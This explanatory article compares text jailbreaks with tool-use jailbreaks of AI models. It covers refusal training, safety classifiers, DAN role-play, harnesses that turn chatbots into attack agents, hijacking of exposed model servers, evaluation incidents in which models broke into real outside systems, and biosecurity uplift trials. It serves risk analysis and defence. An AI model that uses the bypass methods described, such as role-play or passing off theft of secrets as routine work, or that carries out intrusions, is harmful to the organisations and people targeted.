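# Text Jailbreaks and Tool-Use Jailbreaks of AI Models: Why Their Risks Differ

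## What is a jailbreak, and what can one unlock?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, responds to text with text. Its developer trains it to decline certain requests, such as for help with weapons or computer intrusion, and often adds other programs that monitor for dangerous use. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets the model past these safeguards. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a jailbreak could produce only text. Developers have since connected models to web browsers, command lines, email accounts and databases, so a jailbroken model with these connections may carry out a harmful act itself. A text jailbreak produces words or code that a person must still put to use. In a tool-use jailbreak, the model takes harmful actions through tools it can already access.

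### Refusals, classifiers and the ways past them

A refusal is a response in which a model declines a request as harmful. Developers add refusals late in training, largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for a bomb, polite refusals become more common. The model learns this tendency from examples rather than from a list of banned topics, and no set of examples covers every way of phrasing a request. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that training only approximates the boundary between what a model should answer and what it should refuse, so some inputs will always fall on the wrong side.

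Two weaknesses account for most jailbreaks that people write by hand, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). First, a model may understand requests in forms that its safety training didn't cover, such as a rare language. Second, developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between these goals, for example by giving the model a role to act out.

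Refusal training sometimes fails, so developers add safety classifiers, separate models that check inputs, outputs or internal activity and block dangerous use. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a two-stage system in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A detector that uses little compute checks the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. This second classifier checks the user's message and the model's answer together, because an answer in code words looks harmless without the message that set up the code.

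A block by a classifier can look just like a refusal to the user, though the model itself may have been ready to answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set these classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys legitimate users, but it also means that someone who barely gets past the classifier may reach only harmless material.

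That possibility has led to a dispute over what counts as a jailbreak. After a well-known hacker posted screenshots of a supposed Fable 5 jailbreak, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Developers have a reason to prefer this narrower definition, since fewer incidents would count as jailbreaks. It also combines whether a technique got past a safeguard with how useful that was to an attacker, and the two are easier to judge separately.

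### One-off and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks extract a single forbidden answer and fail on the next question. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, explains that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many exchanges with the model. A single toxic sentence can be embarrassing, but a person trying to build something dangerous needs reliable answers to many follow-up questions.

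Sources differ on how broad a jailbreak must be to count as "universal." CNAS requires that the same added text draw out prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Its example is an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and sexual content. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* applies the term to a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, all within one field. A technique described as universal in a report on cyber safeguards could therefore fail on a question about pathogens.

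In the first year of ChatGPT, broad jailbreaks were public and easy to find. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, posted by 803 user accounts. They tried the jailbreaks on six models with questions from 13 forbidden areas, and counted an attempt as a success if the model gave an answer. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. An OpenAI update in November 2023 cut the success rate of most of the jailbreaks to below 10%, but light rewording made the strongest ones work again.

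Breaking the best-defended models now takes more work. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team had broken one model in about ten minutes using an attack that was already public, but needed over seven hours to break another released six months later. Protection also varied by topic. On a single model, the team took around five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse but around ten minutes for other harmful topics, because companies had focused their effort on a few areas. The team still broke every model it tried. Davies concedes that hours of expert time are a rough measure of difficulty. They also cover only the search for a technique, which others can use without repeating that search once it is published.

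### What happens in a tool call

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow. The model's training data cannot contain the answer, but the developer has described a weather tool to the model, giving its name, what it does and the details it needs. The model writes a short structured request that names the tool and fills in the city and date, then stops. A program around the model reads the request, queries a weather service and adds the forecast to the conversation. The model then writes that the user should take an umbrella.

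The structured request is a tool call, an output that a surrounding program called the harness executes. The harness might look up a forecast, run a command or open a web page, and it then returns the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. Others run on the customer's computers, where the customer's code determines what happens to each request.

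The Lisbon example needed only one call. For a longer task, the harness executes each call and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the model's output contains no further call. A model that calls tools, reads the results and chooses the next step in this way is an agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

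A tool call is itself a piece of text, so the same few words can do nothing in one setting and have real consequences in another. If a model writes a command to delete a folder in a chat window with no tools, the command only appears on the screen, but in a harness with a command line, it can run and delete the folder.

The loop also opens a door to a different attack. A jailbreak comes from the user, who wants the model to do something its safeguards forbid. A prompt injection comes from a third party, who plants instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and so turns the model against what the user asked for, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains. (NIST muddies the vocabulary a little by calling some attacks by the user "direct prompt injection"; the third-party kind is then "indirect".)

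### Willingness, capability and access

Jailbreaking a model removes its refusal to misuse the tools that its deployment already provides, but does not add new tools. If the deployment provides none, the user has a chatbot that writes more freely. The term can be misleading because jailbreaking a phone does add functions, by letting its owner install software that the manufacturer had barred.

Harm through a jailbroken model depends on three conditions. The first is willingness, which here means only that the model complies instead of refusing. The second is capability, meaning that the model can do the task well enough to matter. The third is access to the tools, accounts, data and network connections through which an output takes effect. A jailbreak affects willingness, but a model can also comply without one. Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, an early open model, answered most forbidden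 questions with no jailbreak.

The early role-play jailbreaks made a model more willing to comply without giving it any new access. The best known had ChatGPT play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now". According to the internet-culture site Know Your Meme, a Reddit user posted the first guide to it on 15 December 2022, and the character's supposed powers included pretending to use the internet. Kotaku Australia, in *Oh No ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken to Be More Reckless* (2023), described what happened when a user asked for the date and time. In its ordinary voice, ChatGPT replied that it could not provide them. As DAN, it gave a date and a time to the minute and claimed access to any information it liked, although the role had not changed what it was connected to.

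Such prompts stayed in circulation. Kelley (2024), in *5 ChatGPT Jailbreak Prompts Being Used by Cybercriminals*, found a later character on crime forums that also simulated unrestricted internet access. Criminals could use these prompts to get phishing messages and similar text. The text is useful to fraudsters because they already have the access that a text jailbreak doesn't provide, such as an email account and a list of victims.

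OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to tools in March 2023. Until then, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), a language model out of the box could only "emit text", and "another process" had to carry out any instructions in that text. The new tools could do this, but only within narrow limits. The browsing tool could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the tool for running Python code worked in a sealed environment with no internet access. A user who talked the model into filling in a fraudulent form would still have had no tool that could send it, because the surrounding software set that limit and persuading the model could not change it. However, OpenAI's own testers found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails.

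A list of a model's tools does not fully show what an attacker could access, for two reasons. First, a single tool can be very broad. Anthropic publishes ready-made designs for tools that run shell commands or control a desktop, and one of these may give access to nearly everything a person at the same computer could reach, including any account left logged in. Second, the attacker may provide the tools. Most tool use on Anthropic's platform involves tools that customers define and run themselves, so a malicious customer can build a harness for an attack and needs the jailbreak only to make the model cooperate.

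Early jailbreak research tended to overlook whether a jailbroken model was still capable of giving a useful answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) showed that most automated scoring methods gave high marks to any model that was willing to answer, even when the answer was useless. It also suggested that the jailbreaks themselves might be making the models less competent. Reduced competence limits the harm a jailbroken model can do, but this protection is fading. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that more capable models keep more of their performance when jailbroken.

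### Information, artefacts and actions

A jailbreak can produce information, an artefact or an action. Information is an explanation or a set of instructions that someone has to understand and act on. An artefact is a finished thing that someone can use as it stands, such as a working program or a phishing email. An action changes something outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. DAN's boasts were only claims, while the espionage campaign that attackers ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 2025 involved real actions.

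Artefacts, such as computer code, are an awkward case, partly because the work an attacker must do to cause harm with them varies so much. A program may work at the first attempt, or the model may produce twenty candidates of which two work, and the attacker then needs the expertise to tell which. The setting matters too. NIST warns of applications that build a command from a model's output and execute it without human supervision.

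Code is also often dual use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). A program that demonstrates a security flaw can help the owner confirm and repair it, or help an intruder get in. When Anthropic set out what Fable 5's classifiers should block, it listed writing malware as a prohibited use but classed developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) as "high-risk dual use", because security professionals do it every day. On this account, whether the work is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose authorisation, and the code shows neither. The jailbreak over which the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 produced a number of vulnerability findings and one piece of demonstration code, all of which are dual use in this way.

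Whether an artefact is the product of a text jailbreak or a step in a tool-use jailbreak depends on who runs it and against what. Code that a person must copy out and launch still counts as text here. If the model launches the same code against a stranger's server, the model itself has taken the harmful action. A coding agent that writes an exploit and tests it on the user's own practice machine falls in between. It has used tools throughout, but nobody has been harmed, and the exploit remains an artefact until someone uses it against a system they have no right to enter.

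## Why can a jailbroken model with tools do more harm?

### From output to harm

A person who gets forbidden text out of a model still has most of the work to do. They must understand the text, judge whether it is correct, get whatever it calls for and carry it out. Suppose a jailbroken chatbot tells someone how to break into a company's web server. That person still needs software to try the method with, a connection that can't be traced to them, and enough knowledge to notice if the method is meant for a different kind of server. When the first command fails, they have to copy the error message into the chat, wait for another suggestion and try again. They may give up at any of these steps.

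In a tool-use jailbreak, the harness runs each command immediately and returns any error message to the model, which then corrects the command. No one has to understand the method or even look at it. The attacker still has to choose a goal, bypass the model's safeguards and find tools for it to use.

Phishing gives some idea of how much the human steps hold back harm in the text case. Language models write fluent fraudulent emails, so one might have expected a surge of them after ChatGPT appeared. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for one and didn't find it. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023. An industry body, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it put down to the closure of a service that gave away free domain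 names. If losing free web addresses cut attacks that sharply, then writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers. (Criminals may also just have been slow to take up the new tools, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede.)

The same researchers asked chat assistants realistic technical questions of the kind an intruder might ask during an attack. The models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate, and the researchers rated the risk from this use as moderate. They tested models from early 2025, and accuracy has improved a great deal since. The phishing figures are also limited, because they cover models that could write an email but not register a domain or send anything.

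The harm a model can do depends on its access to tools as well as on what it is willing to do, as some accidents in 2026 showed. Anthropic was testing Claude models, without their usual cyber safeguards, on exercises that involved breaking into fictional companies, and a configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which the models entered real systems belonging to outside organisations, and a later Anthropic assessment added a fourth. Nobody had jailbroken these models. They attacked because the exercises called for it, and the same commands would have harmed no one on a sealed network.

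### What changes when the model acts

Tools most directly change how much labour and skill an attacker needs. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's requests using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. For instance, about 67% had it develop malware, which someone must still deploy. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for "lateral movement", which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as good an indicator of a risky account.

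The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skill using the model for live operations. Earlier in the year, a small high-risk group had carried out most of these operations. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score.

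In their data, accounts that used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, which complicates the idea that tools make a jailbreak more dangerous. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which can run commands, and the scoring method gives extra points for agentic tools, so the result is surprising. A likely explanation is that many people with a coding agent had it write malware, then launched the malware themselves. The sample is also limited to accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. The data therefore support a narrower claim, that risk is associated with what the model does inside a live network, and that the product someone uses to reach the model is a poor guide to what it does there.

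A jailbroken model with tools can also work faster, mostly because it sees its errors immediately. Fidelis Security describes a ransomware attack, which the firm Sysdig disclosed in July 2026, in which an AI agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. A person relaying messages between a terminal and a chat window might need that long to copy the error into the chat. An agent can also work through the night. In the Anthropic incidents, single runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

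A person attacking by hand can handle only a few targets at once, but an operator with an agent can give it a long list or start more copies. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company. An agent can easily try many targets, but most attempts still fail, and the techniques that worked in these incidents were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords.

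Agents leave more traces than chatbots do. After a text jailbreak, the developer has a record of the conversation but cannot see what the person did next. After a tool-use jailbreak, the developer may have a record of every command and result, and the target may have its own logs. These records help only if someone reviews them. By its first report, Anthropic had managed to reach two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them only when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. That review missed an intrusion from January 2026, which came to light in August.

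### Counting expected incidents

A simple formula brings the number of targets and the quality of the work together:

*expected incidents = attempts × chance of success*

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people use a jailbreak to get instructions for an attack. If 1% of them try it and 10% of those ten attempts succeed, there is one incident. Now suppose one person runs a jailbroken agent against 30 targets, with the same 10% chance of success at each. The expected number of incidents is three, even though only one person is involved.

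Both cases assume the same chance of success, so the whole difference comes from the number of attempts, 30 against 10. Other assumptions, no less plausible, reverse the result:

| Invented case | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people have instructions, 1% try | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 1,000 people have instructions, 5% try | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| One operator, 30 targets | 30 | 10% | 3 |
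| One operator, 30 targets, less reliable agent | 30 | 2% | 0.6 |
| One operator, banned after 5 targets | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |

In the text case, the result depends most on the share of people who try. At 3%, the two original cases produce the same number of incidents, and above that the instructions cause more than the agent. In the agent's case, the result depends on its reliability and on how long the operator can keep going. All 30 of the agent's attempts rely on one operator's access to one model, so a single ban can end them. The thousand people who have the instructions keep them even after the developer fixes the jailbreak. The formula also leaves out the severity of each incident, which is a serious omission when one success could do irreversible harm, as with a biological weapon.

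*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state, and estimates how much AI changes each factor. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, so AI seems to increase both the number and the effectiveness of attacks.

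These estimates are very uncertain, and the authors advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, and language models playing experts supplied estimates at scale. The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than for probabilities. The invented example has the same weakness, since nobody knows what share of people with harmful instructions will act on them. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, so their results don't measure how much worse a jailbroken agent is than a jailbroken chatbot.

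Feedback matters partly because it lets an attacker notice a failed step and try again. Suppose an attack has six steps, all of which must succeed, and each works 70% of the time. The whole attack then has about a 12% chance of success. If the attacker can retry each failed step once with the same odds, each step works 91% of the time and the whole attack about 57%. People can retry too, but each retry takes them time and patience, while an agent can retry with very little effort. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because a method that has failed once will often fail again for the same reason, and failed attempts can alert the target.

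### Who supplies the tools?

What an attacker gains from a tool-use jailbreak depends on whose tools the model is using. Some belong to the model's provider, such as web search or a tool that runs code on the provider's computers. The provider decides what these tools can do, can restrict them with permissions and sandboxes, and can record every call. A user who jailbreaks the model can misuse these tools only within those limits.

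An attacker can also supply their own harness and use the model over the internet. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did this, according to Guru and colleagues. It ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected open-source intrusion tools to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. The group could have operated these tools by hand, but the model saved it labour by choosing among them, reading the results and deciding what to probe next. People set the direction and handled extracting the data at the end. Anyone can download such tools, so the limits on this kind of attack are the model's ability and whether it complies.

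The tools may instead belong to an organisation whose agent the attacker misuses. A company might connect an assistant to its customer records and internal documents and then let outsiders talk to it. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, warns that attackers could use jailbreaks or prompt injection to redirect such an agent and reach internal resources through it. The attacker then gains access they never had. The attack may take little skill, since an agent allowed to read the payroll can expose it with one tool call. Irregular does not examine this danger further. In practice, the attacker would often not need a jailbreak, because a request for a customer's record can look like ordinary work to the model.

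The consequences of the same jailbreak can therefore differ depending on where the model is deployed. Jailbreaking a provider's chatbot with web search may yield little beyond text. Jailbreaking a model in the attacker's own harness can replace hours of skilled work, and jailbreaking a company's agent can give the attacker access to systems they could not otherwise enter.

### Can any chatbot become an agent?

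Text jailbreaks and tool-use jailbreaks may not differ at all if an attacker can supply the tools. A tool call is only text, so a short program can turn a chatbot into an agent by extracting commands from its ordinary answers, running them and sending back the results.

One such program is *mini-swe-agent*, a free coding agent from a team at Princeton and Stanford with a core of about 100 lines. The only tool it gives the model is a command line. According to its documentation, it doesn't need the model's own tool-calling interface and so runs with "literally any model". With a strong model, it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have confirmed are solvable. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it to compare language models because it adds so little. Earlier releases extracted each command from the model's written answer, while later ones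 use tool calling.

If the objection is right, a provider gains little safety by withholding tools from a model, at least when customers can call the model from their own programs. Anyone able to write or download a hundred lines of code could turn a text jailbreak into a tool-use jailbreak.

On 21 October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack agent that searches the internet for AI models their owners have left open to anyone, and uses them to plan break-ins. Symantec had captured the agent's full instructions that summer with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the hijacked model serves as a "reasoning engine", while the attackers' own software scans for targets, breaks in and installs programs that mine cryptocurrency. The instructions described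 about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec's researchers found no new technique among them, but concluded that combining so many in one self-directed agent lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign.

It would be easy to read this as a mass jailbreak of AI models, but the evidence is weaker than that. Several kinds of safeguard are involved, and the answer to whether the attackers bypassed them differs for each:

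- **Access control** was absent on the open servers. The attackers didn't need to break in, because the owners had never required a password. Symantec's decoy also recorded attempts to use stolen keys, which would get past access control by theft.
- **The model's refusals** were something the attackers tried to bypass. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that their requests carried a jailbreak meant to make commercial models cooperate, partly by presenting the theft of secrets as routine development work. The decoy recorded the request and carried out none of it, so nothing shows that the jailbreak worked.
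- **Monitoring by a provider** is absent when a company runs an open model on its own server. If the attackers come in through a company's paid account with a commercial provider, the provider can still see the traffic, but it appears under the victim's name. Markovic notes that this spares the attackers the bans they would otherwise face.

The case therefore shows that attackers intended to turn other people's models into agents and had built the software to do it, but it does not show that they bypassed any model's refusals or harmed anyone.

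Similar activity appeared on other decoys and exposed servers earlier in the year. Between March and May 2026, the security company Zenity recorded three operators trying to use its decoy servers as the model behind offensive tools. One had aimed an agent at a real auction site before Zenity's sensors blocked it. In June, *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) described an attacker developing an automated break-in tool on an exposed model server, apparently using it only against practice targets. The tool requested at least seven models by name, including a version of Llama, an open model, with its guardrails removed. An attacker who can get such a model doesn't need a jailbreak. Clark cites a count of about 175,000 servers that were open to the internet and running Ollama, the software in this case.

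The objection is right that withholding tools does not stop an attacker who brings their own. But it wrongly treats a jailbreak that yields one forbidden answer as equivalent to one that can support an attack. The two differ in depth, in how reliably they must work, and in what they reveal to the provider.

Depth is how long a jailbreak holds. An attacker who wants a set of instructions may need the model to comply only once. An attacker who uses the model as an agent needs it to comply at every step, while evidence of what it is doing builds up in its context. In another invented example, a jailbroken model has a 1% chance of refusing at each step. It will give a single answer 99% of the time, but will get through 200 steps without a refusal only about 13% of the time. An attacker can program the harness to restart or rephrase after a refusal, so a refusal may delay the attack without ending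 it. Even so, a jailbreak that almost always works in chat can be unreliable over a long operation.

Benchmark scores overstate how reliable a short program would be on a real network. A SWE-bench problem comes with a clear description and a known solution, and a failed attempt has no consequences, whereas a real network is unfamiliar and may have people defending it. In *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, Andrew Ng writes that a few lines of code now produce a "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable agent". He adds that hardly any commercially valuable agents worked that way, because they needed much more code to guide each step. Ng was writing when GPT-5.1 was among the newest models, and he expected agents to need less of this code as models improved, so unreliability is probably a smaller obstacle now.

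The attacker Clark observed had evidently run into this problem. The break-in tool divided its work into narrow stages and gave the model ready-made components for things it could not reliably write itself. In one version, the model could only propose an attack, and a separate program checked whether the attack had worked. The developer added and rewrote stages over about eight hours on the first day, then returned two days later with the additions built in. Building such a tool takes much more effort than writing a hundred-line loop, but once someone has made one, others can use it without repeating the work.

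The remaining difference is how much the provider can see. These models keep no memory between requests, so each time the harness resends the instructions, the list of tools, the results so far and often the name of the target. This is why Zenity and Clark could describe the attackers' tools in such detail. A person who asks a chatbot one question about a security flaw looks much like a student or a system administrator, but a request that includes dozens of intrusion tools and the address of a company's server is easier to recognise as an attack. Attackers do try to disguise such requests. The tool in Clark's case labelled its work as authorised testing at every stage, and a provider often can't check that claim.

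This visibility helps only if someone is watching. Anthropic can search its records for signs of an agent at work inside a network, and Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is building detectors for this. The owner of a forgotten model server has usually set up no such monitoring. Clark says the owner would notice an open port and a busy processor but would not know that the machine was being used to plan a break-in.

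## When is harmful text the greater danger?

When a provider spots a jailbroken agent at work inside someone's network, it can close the account, and the attack loses the model directing it. Closing the account doesn't take back a dangerous answer the user has already received, so a text jailbreak may be the worse of the two when the information could help someone kill large numbers of people.

### Text that nobody can recall

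A company can usually recover from a computer intrusion by restoring its files, changing its passwords and absorbing the cost. Deaths from a biological weapon are irreversible, and a contagious weapon could spread far beyond its first victims. Counting expected incidents gives both events equal weight despite this difference in harm.

An example with invented figures shows how much severity can matter. Suppose jailbroken agents cause 100 break-ins that cost $1 million each, or $100 million in total. Suppose also that a jailbroken chatbot's answers raise the chance of a man-made pandemic costing $10 trillion by one in 100,000. The expected cost of those answers is also $100 million. It would be ten times higher if they raised the chance by one in 10,000, and a tenth as high if they raised it by one in a million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so any ranking of the two harms depends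 on a judgement about how much the text helps.

Disclosure is also permanent. People can copy instructions, translate them and pass them to people who never used the model, and fixing the jailbreak does not remove the copies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies the same concern to safety research. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that even publishing the results of biological safety tests may raise the risk by drawing attention to how someone could misuse AI.

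With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the jailbreak is permanent too. In *Security Stress Test*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI notes that the developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro cannot patch copies people already have, so a shared bypass will work on them indefinitely. According to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. But an attacker can also run an open-weight model as an agent, and no provider could switch that off either. Whether a provider can stop the misuse therefore depends on who controls the model as well as on what the jailbreak produces.

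Some actions are also irreversible. For example, a hospital cannot undo the theft of patient records that an agent has copied. But an agent usually needs the model for each new target, whereas harmful instructions can reach thousands of people without any further use of the model.

### Harm in the words themselves

Some text does harm without anyone carrying out instructions. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal person to end their life, the harm begins when that person reads the reply. Hate speech can frighten or degrade the people it targets, and a sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it wrongs that person even if it is obviously fake. Rescorla (2026), writing on AI security policy, lists realistic explicit content of children and of non-consenting adults among the things existing models can make.

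Cruel messages lack two protections that limit the harm from other text jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes the model less competent, its instructions for a weapon may be wrong and therefore useless, but this makes little difference to a cruel message, which doesn't have to be accurate. Hurting someone with a cruel message also requires no laboratory or special skill.

Some of these harms depend on tools more than others. A racist tirade in a private chat reaches only the person who asked for it, and to hurt its targets, it has to be posted from an account. A reply that encourages self-harm can hurt the person reading it without any tools. That reader may also be the person who got past the safeguards, and then banning them afterward protects nobody.

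Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that covers self-harm, child safety, weapons content and other harms. It scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones of the same type, since a model that refused everything would otherwise score highest. This matters particularly for self-harm, because a model that won't discuss suicide at all may fail someone looking for help. The index leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

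A benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons tests each model with and without publicly known jailbreaks and reports the drop in acceptable answers for each type of hazard.

### Between instructions and a weapon

Someone with instructions for a biological weapon would still have to obtain the materials and equipment and do delicate laboratory work, some of which people learn only by practice. Biologists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge. If the need for it is a high barrier, a text jailbreak adds little to the risk.

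Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the barrier directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though not everyone attempted all five. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and pick the right materials from an inventory. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly indicates how much a jailbreak could help.

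Access to the models made no clear difference to the main result. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

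The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study's conditions were easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But participants could not study between sessions, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined attacker could do.

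Novices gained much more from models when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That multiplier sounds larger than the underlying change, which was a rise from 5% to 17% according to the commentary *Novice Uplift?*. Experts had also taken four of the sets, and novices with models outscored them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

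Almost 90% of participants in that study told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. However, the models were from 2025, and some developers have since strengthened their biological safeguards.

Together, these two studies suggest that the laboratory itself held novices back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a further cause, based on the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Hong's trial. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set, which needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly because they had requested the right pieces, but many had also requested others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them completed the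 task.

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore about 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56), so wrong advice from the models explains some of the failures that had looked like a lack of skill. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

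Other researchers doubt that the skill barrier was ever very high. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic hands-on techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. It also argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

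Hong's trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the participants without AI models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, even with a laboratory provided, so learning the separate skills was evidently not enough for most people.

Greater success in the laboratory would raise the risk of an attack less than proportionally. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Repeating the trial would be slow and expensive. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million and says that a trial on this scale took four people more than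 a year. The best laboratory evidence therefore comes from models that are well out of date, and the errors that held back their users are becoming less common.

### What it takes to get dangerous text

A text jailbreak is a serious danger only if people can get it to work, and how easily they can varies widely between models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI in the summer of 2026. The team split known jailbreaks into 67 components and put these together in 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by an experienced tester. They tried the combinations on harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

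| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert designs | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

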